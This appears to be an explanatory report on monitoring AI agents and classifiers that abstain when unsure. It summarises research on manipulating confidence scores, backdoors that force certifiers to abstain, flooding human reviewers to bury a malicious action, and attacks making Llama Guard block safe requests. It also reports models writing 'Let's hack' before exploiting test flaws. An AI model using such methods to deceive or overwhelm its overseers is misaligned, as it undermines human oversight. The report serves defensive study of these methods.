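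| Possible gain | Actions a day | Share to audit | Audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 6.8% | 68 |
| $10 | 99,000 | 0.07% | 71 |

Two reviewers could manage the total of 139 audits a day. Auditing everything at the higher rate would take about 6,800 a day. Within each row, audits are drawn at random from passed and ambiguous actions alike, so nobody is audited for being unclear. The operator should estimate the possible gain from what the action can reach, such as a payment system or customer records, rather than from the request's description, which a wrongdoer may control.

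## Protect the confidence estimate from manipulation

Someone might manipulate the monitor's confidence estimate to control which cases it classifies as ambiguous. This differs from a wrongdoer being deliberately unclear, which leaves the monitor working as designed. An attacker could manipulate the estimate to get bad cases past review or to overwhelm the reviewers. An operator could do it to turn people away without openly refusing them.

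### Why accuracy checks miss the damage

In the ten invented cases used to trace the risk-coverage curve, the monitor got seven right, and abstaining below 80% confidence cut its total penalty from 3 to 1.6. Suppose someone changes its confidence scores but none of its verdicts, so that all three mistakes score above 80% and three of the correct verdicts score below it. The monitor still gets seven right, but it now abstains on three correct verdicts and none of its mistakes. Its penalty rises to 3.6, which is worse than the 3 it would get by never abstaining.

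Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this to image classifiers. Their attacker could make tiny changes to the images and knew what each one really showed. The changes left every answer as it was, but raised the confidence of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones. The last three columns give the error rate among the answers a user would keep, averaged over all levels of coverage:

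| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | No attack | Attacker who sees only the answers | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 45.7% | 55.5% |

The attacker with full access changed images by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, yet a user who kept only the most confident fifth of EfficientNet's answers would have found almost all of them wrong. Averaging the confidence of five ResNet50 networks reduced the damage, but the error rate still rose from 6% to between 29% and 38%. For SelectiveNet, a design that learns when to abstain, the error rate among the answers it kept rose from 0.7% to 8.3% on a simpler set of images.

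An operator who tracks only accuracy would not notice any of this. Checking where known mistakes fall in the confidence ranking helps, for example by planting misbehaviour and recording how confidently the monitor passes it. That test works if the attacker has changed the monitor itself, but it misses an attacker that tampers only with its own inputs, because the planted cases will look normal.

Language models have a similar weakness, though attacks on them are easier to notice. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered the questions, instructions or worked examples given to models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, while trying to preserve the meaning. The models' average stated confidence fell by up to 30%. But their answers often changed as well, so an accuracy check would have exposed the tampering. In some tests, the models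 changed their answers to every question they had originally got right. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried didn't help or made matters worse. Some of the edits were ordinary typos and synonyms, which suggests that a user writing in a second language could lower a monitor's confidence by accident.

### Forcing the monitor to abstain

An attacker who can't control an oversight system's verdict may still be able to stop it from reaching one. Early work on this looked at certifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input could have altered a classifier's answer. If the proof fails, the classifier abstains and a fallback, often a person, takes over. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that someone involved in training could plant a hidden trigger that makes the proofs fail.

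The damage depended on how much of the training the attacker controlled. With full control, the attacker could cut the share of handwritten digits with a proven answer from 95% to zero whenever the trigger was present, while accuracy stayed at 98.6%. Without the trigger, the model behaved almost exactly as before, so tests before deployment would have found nothing. An attacker who could only add poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the training data cut the share from 88% to 16% in one setup, but accuracy on the triggered images also fell, from 98% to 29%. Of three defences against hidden triggers, two detected nothing and the third restored the share to 38% at best.

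A certifier proves that an answer is stable, but a wrong answer can also be stable. With one training method, the poisoned model kept 94% of its proofs on triggered images, while its accuracy on those images averaged 9%.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load. In the running example that would take more than 1,000 reviewers, so no operator will do it. A much smaller attack would still overwhelm the team. If an attacker made 5% of the innocent actions that normally pass look ambiguous, reviewers would get about 4,900 extra cases a day, and the operator would need 51 more reviewers. The likelihood ratio of an ambiguous verdict would also fall from 15 to about 4, because so many more innocent actions would receive one. Each ambiguous action would then be weaker evidence against whoever took it, even though the deployment was under attack.

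A flood of cases can also hide a single bad action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates an attacker who buries one malicious action among harmless ones, and a reviewer who tires as cases arrive. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, burying the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack didn't begin to succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time at either escalation rate. The exact numbers depend on an assumed model of fatigue, but the result is a reason to limit how many cases one agent can add to a shared queue. Cases over the limit can wait without delaying other agents or rushing the reviewer.

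A user whose requests look suspicious may be the victim of an attack. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) examines safeguards that block unsafe requests to language models. In the study, the attacker can alter the template that a user's software adds to every request, perhaps through a security flaw or by offering a tampered template for download. An attacker with full access to Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safeguard, could find a string of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of a user's safe requests. An attacker who could only send queries got up to 87% blocked on the same model, but less than 16% on GPT-4o. The latest version of Llama Guard was more vulnerable than the first.

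Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but they also left the safeguard catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagging over 10% of safe ones. If the operator suspends users whose requests keep looking unsafe, the attacker can get an innocent user suspended.

### When the operator manufactures doubt

Abstention can make a system look less harmful than it is, even when nobody intends it to. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes a system that denied only 0.005% of legitimate access requests but escalated 76% of them. If an escalation is a tenth as bad for the applicant as a denial, this system does as much harm as one that wrongly denies 7.6% of requests. The paper recommends reporting both rates and stating how much harm an escalation is assumed to do relative to a denial. The system it ranked best changed five times as that assumed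 harm rose from zero to about a fifth of a denial's.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator could deliberately lower a model's confidence for certain people. A lender who wants to avoid certain applicants could label them "uncertain" and send them through a slow, demanding review until many give up, and regulators would see few rejections. Rabanser and colleagues proved that anyone who owns a neural network can build a version with different confidence scores for a chosen group and the same outputs for everyone else. They also developed a practical training method that lowers confidence for the group while keeping the model's answers correct.

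In one test, a model predicted whether borrowers would repay. The manipulation targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. Training pushed the model's confidence about this group towards 60%, though it was still right about 94% of them. A lender who abstained whenever confidence fell below, say, 80% would send nearly all of them to review. An audit of the model's accuracy, overall or within the group, would find no change.

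### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

This kind of manipulation leaves a trace, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues' audit looks for that underconfidence. Lenders won't usually hand over their models, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

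1. The operator commits to a particular model, in a way that prevents swapping it later.
2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes.
3. The operator runs the model on these cases and proves that each answer and confidence score came from the committed model.
4. The protocol groups the cases by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers.
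5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is within a publicly agreed tolerance.

The operator can't invent scores, and the auditor learns nothing about the model's inner workings. The table shows how the manipulation affected four models, with the gaps between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

| Prediction | Targeted group (share of cases) | Accuracy before, after | Average gap before, after | Gap at the targeted confidence level |
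|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Young home-improvement borrowers with low scores (2.2%) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Income | Married professionals (8.4%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photograph | White men (22.9%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Type of object | Willow trees (1.0%) | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | 58.5 |

The last column shows why the audit checks each confidence level separately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a realistic tolerance for the average gap might be 1 to 3 points. At 3 points, the manipulated loan and income models would pass, while both image models would fail even without manipulation. The gaps at the targeted level are much larger, but the study doesn't report how often a fixed tolerance would catch manipulated models or wrongly fail unmanipulated ones.

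A more careful operator might also be harder to catch. Lowering confidence by about 34 points for 2.2% of borrowers can add only about 0.7 points to the average gap, yet the gap rose by 2, presumably because the retraining also disturbed the model's confidence in other cases. That made the manipulation easier to detect. Even at the targeted confidence level, the gap was 11 points rather than 34, probably because borrowers whose cases really were uncertain had similar scores and diluted it. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should therefore calculate the gap for that group alone.

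The operator could shrink the gap by lowering confidence less, but more of the targeted people would then stay above the abstention threshold. With the mildest version tested on the loan model, the gap at the targeted level was only 4 points, but the confidence scores of targeted and other borrowers overlapped much more.

Detection depends on the reference data. In the experiments, it became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the targeted group from that data, and when none were left, only slight underconfidence remained. The loan test used 9,000 cases, of which about 194 belonged to the group. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 22. The auditor also needs to know the right answers, which is difficult in lending because people who never got a loan had no chance to repay it. If the operator supplies the data, the auditor has to trust that it represents the people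 the model will be used to assess.

Computing time is another limit. At 0.42 seconds per case, the loan audit takes about an hour. Auditing the age-estimation model takes 333 seconds per photograph, or 18 days for the 4,741 in its reference set. Large language models have far more parameters, so for now their operators would probably have to give the auditor supervised access instead.

Failing the audit doesn't prove intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues say a failure should lead to further investigation. The audit tests only the model, so it can't detect later tampering with the inputs.

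### Ambiguity beyond what the inputs warrant

The manipulated loan model can give the same 60% confidence score to a borrower whose future is truly uncertain and to a targeted borrower. But it is right about 60% of the time for the first kind of borrower and 94% of the time for the second. This is suspicious because the model reports more doubt about targeted borrowers than their cases justify.

The same comparison works for an agent monitor. Suppose agents rename 1,000 files and change the structure of databases 1,000 times a day, and the monitor normally classifies 5 of the renamings and 200 of the database changes as ambiguous. If it classifies 50 renamings as ambiguous one day, the roughly 45 above the usual number need an explanation. The usual 200 ambiguous database changes don't, even though there are more of them.

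To find the explanation, an operator can keep a fixed set of labelled actions and run the monitor on them every day. If more of these become ambiguous, the monitor has changed; otherwise, the new actions are probably different. This test would miss a hidden trigger like the one Lorenz and colleagues planted, unless the set contained it. Whether the monitor or the actions changed, the excess ambiguity is evidence of interference or malfunction, but not yet evidence against the agent or user involved. They may have caused it, but the targeted borrowers and the user with the tampered template didn't.

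In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a monitor on this principle for agents that maintain machinery. Each agent reads sensor data, predicts how long an engine will last and orders repairs. An attacker who alters the readings slightly can make a healthy engine look worn out, or a failing one look healthy. The monitor relies on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life never goes up, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If a prediction departs too far from that pattern, given the engine's own history, a person takes over.

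On 10,196 stretches of simulated engine data, the share of healthy cases in which a covert attack could succeed fell from 53% to 5%. The share in which an attack could hide a failing engine fell from 15% to zero. The monitor escalated 2.7% of untampered cases, within the 5% limit the researchers had set.

They also proved that the expected share of untampered cases escalated stays within the chosen limit, averaged over engines. The proof requires complete histories from similar engines, at least 19 for a 5% limit. Setting the threshold from individual readings doesn't work, because consecutive readings overlap and one escalation can lead to more. When they tried this with a 5% limit, the monitor escalated 14%. The guarantee doesn't cover tampered cases, and Arunkumar and colleagues accept that an attacker who can't change a decision may still force the system to escalate it.

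Some agent actions obey laws as strict as this one, though most don't. A command that should only read files must leave them unchanged, and a total in a report must equal the sum of its entries. Checks like these don't depend on a confidence score, so manipulating the score doesn't defeat them.

### What wider abstention and better training achieve

Operators could widen the ambiguous band so that tampered cases fall into it. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that this raises the error rate on ordinary cases as it lowers the rate on tampered ones, whichever cases the band takes in. The paper counts an ordinary case as an error if the classifier gets it wrong or abstains, and a tampered case as an error only if the classifier gives a wrong answer. When the band widens, each ordinary case newly inside it that the classifier would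 have got right becomes an error, and each tampered case it would have got wrong stops being one.

By this measure, a classifier that always abstains is perfectly robust, even though it sends every case to the reviewers, which is what an attacker trying to flood them wants. Forced abstentions should therefore count as a cost. At $5 a review and $10,000 a miss, a wider band breaks even if it prevents one miss for every 2,000 extra reviews. The flood of 4,900 extra cases would cost about $24,500 a day, as much as two or three misses.

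*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) has a more reassuring result about people who manipulate their inputs to get a favourable decision. A decision-maker who anticipates how people will respond and abstains optimally never does worse than one who can't abstain. This is partly true by definition, since never abstaining is one of the options. In practice, the hard part is predicting how people will respond.

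Another approach is to make the confidence scores harder to disturb. The usual defence against tampering is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on tampered examples so that its answers stay the same. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against their attack on confidence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six versions of adversarial training on small images and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made the confidence ranking worse. When the error rate under attack had to be at most 5%, three strong versions could give answers for only 18% to 26% of the images.

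Their alternative, evidential adversarial training, has the network output an amount of evidence for each answer. The relative amounts give the probabilities, and the total reflects the network's overall support. During training, a simulated attacker searches for the small change to an image that distorts this evidence most, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable. The results below are averages over untampered and attacked images. The last column is the share of all images that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage.

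| Training method | Accuracy | Accepted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.1% | 7.9% |
| IKL-AT, a recent version | 69.9% | 8.0% |
| TRADES-AWP, the best earlier trade-off | 70.3% | 7.7% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.8% | 6.5% |

The new method reduces accepted mistakes by about 15% compared with the best earlier trade-off and improves accuracy. It is still far from secure, since about 44% of its answers under attack were wrong. The main tests used attacks designed to change the classifier's answers, so they don't show how well the method would resist an attacker who leaves the answers alone and manipulates the confidence estimates.

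### From image classifiers to agent monitors

Accuracy checks have the same blind spot with any monitor that abstains, but the image studies are a poor guide to how much damage to expect. An attacker can adjust every pixel of a photograph without changing what it shows, but most changes to a command change what it does. The attacker has more freedom with comments, file names and the surrounding text.

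An attacker also needs to tamper with other people's innocent actions to reverse a whole ranking, but a misbehaving agent usually controls only its own actions. It can try to make a bad action look innocent, which is ordinary evasion, or submit many unclear actions to use up reviewers' time. If it can edit shared material, such as a template, a software library or a project's instructions to agents, it may be able to make other agents' actions look doubtful too.

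The gap between full access and queries alone in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that an attacker's access to the monitor matters a great deal. An operator who uses an unmodified, publicly available model as the monitor gives every attacker nearly full access. GPT-4o's greater resistance may be partly due to its abilities, and current models are much stronger, but that is a reason to test them rather than assume they are safe. Operators can also make probing harder by telling a blocked agent why it was blocked but not its score or the threshold. The agent can still correct an honest mistake, but it learns less about how close it came to passing.

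## Require clarity where it is cheap to provide

Most ambiguous cases in the running example are innocent because the monitor can't classify 2% of innocent actions. An operator may be able to lower that figure by requiring users and agents to be clear. If the figure fell to 0.1%, reviewers would get 103 ambiguous cases a day instead of 2,003, and the share that were misbehaviour would rise from 0.15% to about 2.9%.

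A requirement needs a consequence for breaking it, though, and some people who break it will be innocent. American transport regulators, the federal courts and Google have all had to decide how to treat people who provide unclear evidence. The regulators and the courts softened their rules after harsher ones caused trouble.

### Urine samples that hide the answer

American employers must test pilots, lorry drivers and other transport workers for drugs. A worker who has taken drugs can try to hide it by drinking a lot of water, adding a chemical to the urine sample or handing in something other than their own urine. Laboratories therefore measure the sample's creatinine, a waste product in normal urine, and its specific gravity, which is its density compared with water.

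The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.88* classes a sample as dilute if it has at least 2 but less than 20 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre and a specific gravity between 1.0010 and 1.0030. A sample is substituted if it has less than 2 milligrams and a specific gravity of at most 1.0010 or at least 1.0200. Laboratories report a sample as invalid when something, such as a medicine, prevents a reliable result. If the laboratory finds no drugs, the rules lead to these outcomes:

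| Laboratory's finding | What happens next | Result on record |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute, creatinine above 5 | Employer may order one more test, normally unobserved | Negative, or the second test's result |
| Dilute, creatinine 2 to 5 | Immediate second test under observation | The second test's result |
| Invalid, acceptable medical explanation | Usually nothing | Cancelled |
| Invalid, no explanation | Immediate second test under observation | First test cancelled |
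| Substituted | Employee must show that the sample could be natural | Refusal to test, unless the employee succeeds |

The consequences are mild where innocent causes are common. Drinking a lot of water can dilute a sample, so an employer can order a second test, but not a third just because the second was also dilute. Under Section 40.197 of the same regulation, the employer must also announce its policy in advance and treat all employees alike. Invalid results lead to more scrutiny, but Section 40.207 forbids employers to suspend someone from safety-sensitive work because of a cancelled test, or to count one as a pass for a new recruit.

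The harshest outcome, which follows a substituted result, also applies to the fewest people. In 2025, 0.36% of federally mandated urine tests at the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics (2026) were invalid and 0.02% were substituted. A physician called a medical review officer interviews employees with substituted results. Section 40.145 puts the burden of proof on the employee, who may get up to five days to produce medical evidence. The officer must reject some explanations outright, such as the claim that bleach entered the sample through the body, which the Department of Transportation doesn't accept.

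The second test is useful because someone watches the employee give the sample, which makes tampering much harder. Being watched is humiliating, so the officer first asks about medicines and other innocent causes. Under Section 40.159, the matter normally ends if the second sample is invalid for the same reason as the first, but the employee must take another observed test if the reason is different. Stopping after two matching results makes sense if a medical condition tends to spoil every sample in the same way, and it is another example of counting a shared cause only once. When the job requires a negative result, the Department of Transportation lets a doctor look for signs of drug use instead, and the employee gets a negative result if the doctor finds none.

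Even with these protections, an applicant could be turned down for a job because of a dilute negative result. J. J. Keller's *What happens when an employer receives a report of a dilute specimen?* (2025) explains that a dilute negative is a valid negative, but that the rules don't oblige an employer to hire anyone.

### When innocent people broke the rule

The limit for a substituted sample used to be 5 milligrams of creatinine instead of 2. When the department reviewed the science in 2000, it concluded that people were very unlikely to produce such samples naturally. But a few employees then did so in front of doctors. In *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2003), the department accepted that a very small but "not insignificant" number of people could do this. It began requiring a second, observed test for samples between 2 and 5 milligrams instead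 of treating them as refusals. It expected the change to make cheating slightly easier for a time, but thought that was worth it to avoid accusing innocent people.

The department tested so many people that "very unlikely" wasn't good enough. It estimated that about 2,000 of the several million samples tested each year met the old definition of substituted. If there were 5 million tests a year and 1 in 10,000 innocent people naturally gave such a sample, 500 of the 2,000 supposed refusals would have come from innocent people. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would have required testing about 30,000 innocent people without finding one such sample.

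The mistake was also slow to correct. From September 1998 until January 2001, medical review officers had no procedure for hearing an employee's explanation. In its 2007 *Informational Notice Regarding Certain Substituted Specimens*, the department offered to reconsider findings made between 1998 and 2003, but only for people who could document that they naturally produced such samples, which could mean finding the evidence themselves up to nine years after losing a job.

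In 2023, the department required a saliva test whenever a urine test had to be observed and no observer of the same sex was available. Nobody could comply, because the saliva test needed two certified laboratories and there were none. *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2026) corrected what the department called an "inadvertent factual impossibility" by allowing observed urine tests until saliva tests are available. Employers will then get 18 months to prepare. Before penalising anyone for a missing log or form, an operator should confirm that the system can produce it.

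### Evidence that someone has lost

In American civil lawsuits, each side must preserve documents that may matter to the case. If a company deletes emails, the court can't know whether they would have helped the company or its opponent. Until 2015, federal courts disagreed about what to infer. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, reports that several regional appeals courts let judges treat lost evidence as unfavourable to the side that lost it, even if that side had only been careless. According to the official commentary reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 37*, fear of severe sanctions led companies to spend too much on preserving data.

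The federal rule on lost electronic evidence, which took effect in December 2015, asks these questions in order:

1. Should the party have preserved the information for the lawsuit?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace?
4. Did the loss harm the other side, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rule provides no remedy. If the loss was careless but harmful, the court can do only what is needed to repair the harm. The court can presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may presume so, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of that information. Allman (2024) calls this a "specific intent" requirement. The change doesn't cover paper documents or other physical evidence.

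In *Borum v. Brentwood Village* (2019), a case in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., an employee of a plaintiff, One DC, deleted relevant data after the lawsuit began. The defendants asked the court to dismiss One DC from the case. The court found no intent to deprive the defendants of the data, so it awarded them some fees and costs instead.

An invented example shows what the intent requirement achieves. Suppose half of all parties hold damaging documents, 5% of parties lose their documents through carelessness regardless of content, and a tenth of the parties who still have damaging documents delete them on purpose. Documents then disappear in 14.5% of cases where they are damaging and 5% where they aren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. A court that always presumed that missing documents were damaging would be wrong about a quarter of the time. If it presumed this only after deliberate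 deletions, it would always be right. After careless losses it would be wrong half the time, because these are equally likely whether or not the documents are damaging, a likelihood ratio of 1. But intent is hard to prove, and a party that deletes documents and successfully pleads carelessness may pay only costs.

### Code that reviewers cannot read

In October 2018, Google banned obfuscated code from extensions, the small programs that add features to its Chrome browser. Obfuscated code is code rewritten to make it hard to understand. According to Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018), over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked from its store contained such code.

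Google didn't report the share of obfuscated extensions that were bad, which is a different figure. If 2% of submitted extensions were bad and 5% of the good ones were obfuscated, only about 22% of obfuscated extensions would be bad. Google didn't need a higher figure to justify the ban, because the ban requires developers to submit readable code and doesn't accuse anyone of writing malware. A developer with nothing to hide can meet that requirement.

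The ban was also fairly easy to obey. It applied at once to new extensions, but developers of existing ones had 90 days to replace their code. Google still allowed minification, which shrinks a program by removing spaces and shortening names, because it makes programs faster and reviewers can check the code. Some developers may have wanted obfuscation to protect their work from copying, but Google argued that it won't stop a determined copier because extension code runs on the user's own computer.

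A malware detector that relies on a similar signal, packing, has a much weaker basis for suspicion. Packing a program means compressing or encrypting it so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Malware authors pack programs to hide what they do, but legitimate companies also do it to protect intellectual property and prevent unlicensed use. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that inspect programs without running them. Packed programs retained some information that helped the classifiers, but it didn't necessarily reflect what the programs did. The classifiers performed poorly on programs packed with tools missing from their training data, and careless training produced many false positives. The researchers suspected that such mistakes had also corrupted the labels used in earlier studies.

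Suppose 60% of malware and 10% of legitimate software is packed, and 1 program in 10,000 on a company's computers is malware. Malware is then six times as likely to be packed as legitimate software, but a packed program still has only about a 0.06% chance of being malware. Nobody has told all legitimate developers to stop packing their programs, and many have good reasons to continue. Packing therefore doesn't break a rule, and the detector needs other evidence, such as how the program behaves when run in isolation.

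### When a penalty for being unclear is fair

These cases suggest that a penalty is fair only if people know the rule in advance, can comply easily, rarely have an innocent reason for failing to, and get a second chance. The penalty should also be for breaking the rule, without a presumption that they committed the offence they might have been hiding.

| Case | Notice | Easy to comply | Innocent failures rare | Second chance | No presumption of hidden offence |
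|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted urine | Yes | Yes | Probably, at the lower limit | Medical evidence, or a test by another laboratory | Yes, but with an equally severe penalty |
| Lost electronic evidence | Partly | Often costly | No | If the evidence can be replaced | Yes, unless the loss was deliberate |
| Obfuscated extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by resubmitting | Yes |
| Classifier that equates packing with malware | No | No | No | Rarely | No |

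How much each condition matters depends on the consequence, so not every rule has to meet all of them. Google can reject obfuscated code without knowing why the developer used it, because the developer can submit a readable version. A court needs proof of intent before it presumes what lost evidence contained, because the evidence can't be replaced and the presumption may decide the case.

The last condition makes it hard to decide how large the penalty should be. A substituted sample is recorded as a refusal to test, which is more accurate than a finding of drug use. Yet the consequences are usually the same as for a positive test, and Section 40.191 prevents arbitrators and state courts from setting them aside. If a refusal had milder consequences, everyone who expected to test positive would have a reason to refuse. A penalty for being unclear therefore has to be about as severe as the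 penalty for the hidden offence, which makes it dangerous to innocent people who fail to be clear.

A second chance can avoid this problem. A worker who spoils a sample to hide drug use gains little if the next test is immediate and observed, so the first failure needs no punishment. Similarly, an operator can hold an unclear command until the agent rewrites it. A second chance is safer than a penalty while nobody knows how many innocent parties will fail. The Transportation Department's experience suggests that even careful regulators can misjudge that number.

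### How much clarity is worth

Clear procedures save reviewers' time and also make stricter responses affordable. The table uses the response costs assumed earlier: $20 to block an innocent action, $0.50 to run a reversible version that prevents 80% of the damage, and $10,000 of damage from each of the day's three bad ambiguous actions. The middle row uses the rate of invalid drug tests as a rough estimate of what a well-practised procedure might achieve.

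| Innocent actions that are ambiguous | Ambiguous cases a day | Share that is misbehaviour | Cheapest response | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,003 | 0.15% | Run a reversible version | $7,000 |
| 0.36% | 363 | 0.8% | Run a reversible version | $6,180 |
| 0.1% | 103 | 2.9% | Block | $2,000 |

Cutting innocent ambiguity to 0.1% saves $5,000 a day, or five cents for each of the 100,000 actions. If agents take 50 actions per task, the operator could spend up to $2.50 per task on clarity. That would cover two and a half minutes of a user's time, valued at the running example's reviewer rate of $1 a minute. Stopping at 0.36% would save only about 40 cents per task, although it would also cut the reviewers' queue by more than four fifths. The savings would be larger for actions with no reversible version.

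The calculation assumes that wrongdoers can't use the new procedures to look innocent. If a false explanation got one of the three bad actions past the monitor, the total cost would rise to $12,000, more than before the change. Operators should therefore ask for information they can check, such as a list of the files a command will delete, and give little weight to an assurance that the deletion is safe.

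The improvement still wouldn't justify presuming guilt, since 97% of the remaining ambiguous cases would be innocent. An ambiguous action would be as likely to be misbehaviour as innocent only if the operator reduced innocent ambiguity to three actions a day, or 0.003%.

### Scope, purpose and logs

The user is usually the person who can say what an agent is allowed to change. Claude Code's check wrongly blocked far fewer actions when Yang and colleagues stated the scope, but they took the wording from an answer key. Users would probably do worse if they had to write the scope from scratch. The software can help by proposing a scope, such as "delete local branches unchanged for 90 days and leave remote branches alone", and asking the user to confirm or correct it.

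If the user doesn't specify a scope, the system can apply a narrow default, such as letting the agent change only files it created during the task. The agent would have to ask before changing anything else. This limits the damage without recording a fault against an agent whose instructions were incomplete.

The agent can state the purpose of an action that is hard to reverse. Before deleting branches, it could list their exact names, identify the part of the request that permits the deletion and describe the expected result. The software can then compare the list with what the command would do. If the agent sends an encoded script or a pattern that hides the targets, the system can return it with instructions to write it plainly. This should apply to the commands the agent writes, and not to every library it installs, since legitimate libraries are often minified or compiled. (A model's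 written reasoning is harder to regulate in this way, because the model may be unable to make it clear.)

A declaration that doesn't match the command is better evidence of misbehaviour than an unclear command, because the operator can prove the mismatch. It may still be an honest mistake, so the agent should normally get one chance to correct it while the action is on hold. But a mismatch that hides a dangerous effect should go straight to a reviewer.

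Logs should come from the platform wherever possible, so that the agent can't choose what to leave out. When part of a log is missing, the operator can check, in much the same order as the federal courts, whether anyone had a duty to keep the record, whether another copy exists, and why the original disappeared. A storage failure isn't evidence against the agent. If the agent switched off logging despite an instruction to leave it on, it breached that instruction, whatever it did next. But it may have been trying to free disk space, so the operator needs evidence about why it switched logging off before presuming that it was hiding misbehaviour.

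Before attaching any penalty to these requirements, the operator should run them for a trial period in which failures only trigger a request for clarification. If 3,000 tasks known to be innocent produce no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate for innocent tasks of that kind is below 0.1%. If failures do occur, the operator should examine their causes as well as count them. A form that users can't complete in their own language, or a tool that never produces the required log, will keep making the same innocent people fail until the operator fixes it.

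## Judge unreadable or missing reasoning by AI models

Demanding clear reasoning from a model is riskier than demanding clear commands, because the demand can change what the model writes. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Sometimes this text is garbled, fragmentary or missing, and the operator has to decide whether that makes the next action more suspicious.

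### Why overseers read the reasoning

Training for reasoning models mostly rewards the final answer and leaves the working alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the working can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. (Some monitors do without it. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the agent's own explanations.)

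Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans this way. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce, so a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, has to go through the written text, which acts as working memory. The second is propensity. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to.

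A model's need to write out its reasoning is a stronger safeguard than its tendency to do so, because the tendency can disappear without the model becoming less capable. The need exists only on hard tasks, though, and even then a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Missing reasoning on an easy task therefore means little, but if a model skips it on a task it has never managed without writing, someone should find out how it got the answer.

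### Innocent causes of garbled and terse text

The best-known measurements of garbled reasoning were largely the result of a faulty server. Jose (2025) had an AI judge score the illegibility of reasoning by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 100 hard science questions with three attempts at each. The average score was 4.3, and about a fifth of the transcripts scored 7 or more. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different hosting company. The average fell to 2.3, and no transcript scored above 5. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper didn't support some of its conclusions.

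Of the 60 most garbled transcripts, 42 led to wrong answers. Based on nostalgebraist's figures, garbling that bad was about 3.5 times as common with wrong answers as with the rest. Hard questions don't fully explain this, because on the questions with the worst garbling, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the first host and 48% with the second. An operator who sees garbled reasoning therefore has good reason to check the answer and the server, but neither a wrong answer nor a server fault implies misbehaviour.

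Training that rewards only the final answer can also make reasoning harder to read, because nothing keeps the text close to ordinary English. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter thinks o3's style drifted, and doubts that this was an efficient private language because it repeats a word for no apparent purpose.

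Reasoning is often terse simply because developers pay for every word. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that training for brevity produced a telegraphic style ("cosine even, sine odd"), most of which disappeared when later training focused on accuracy.

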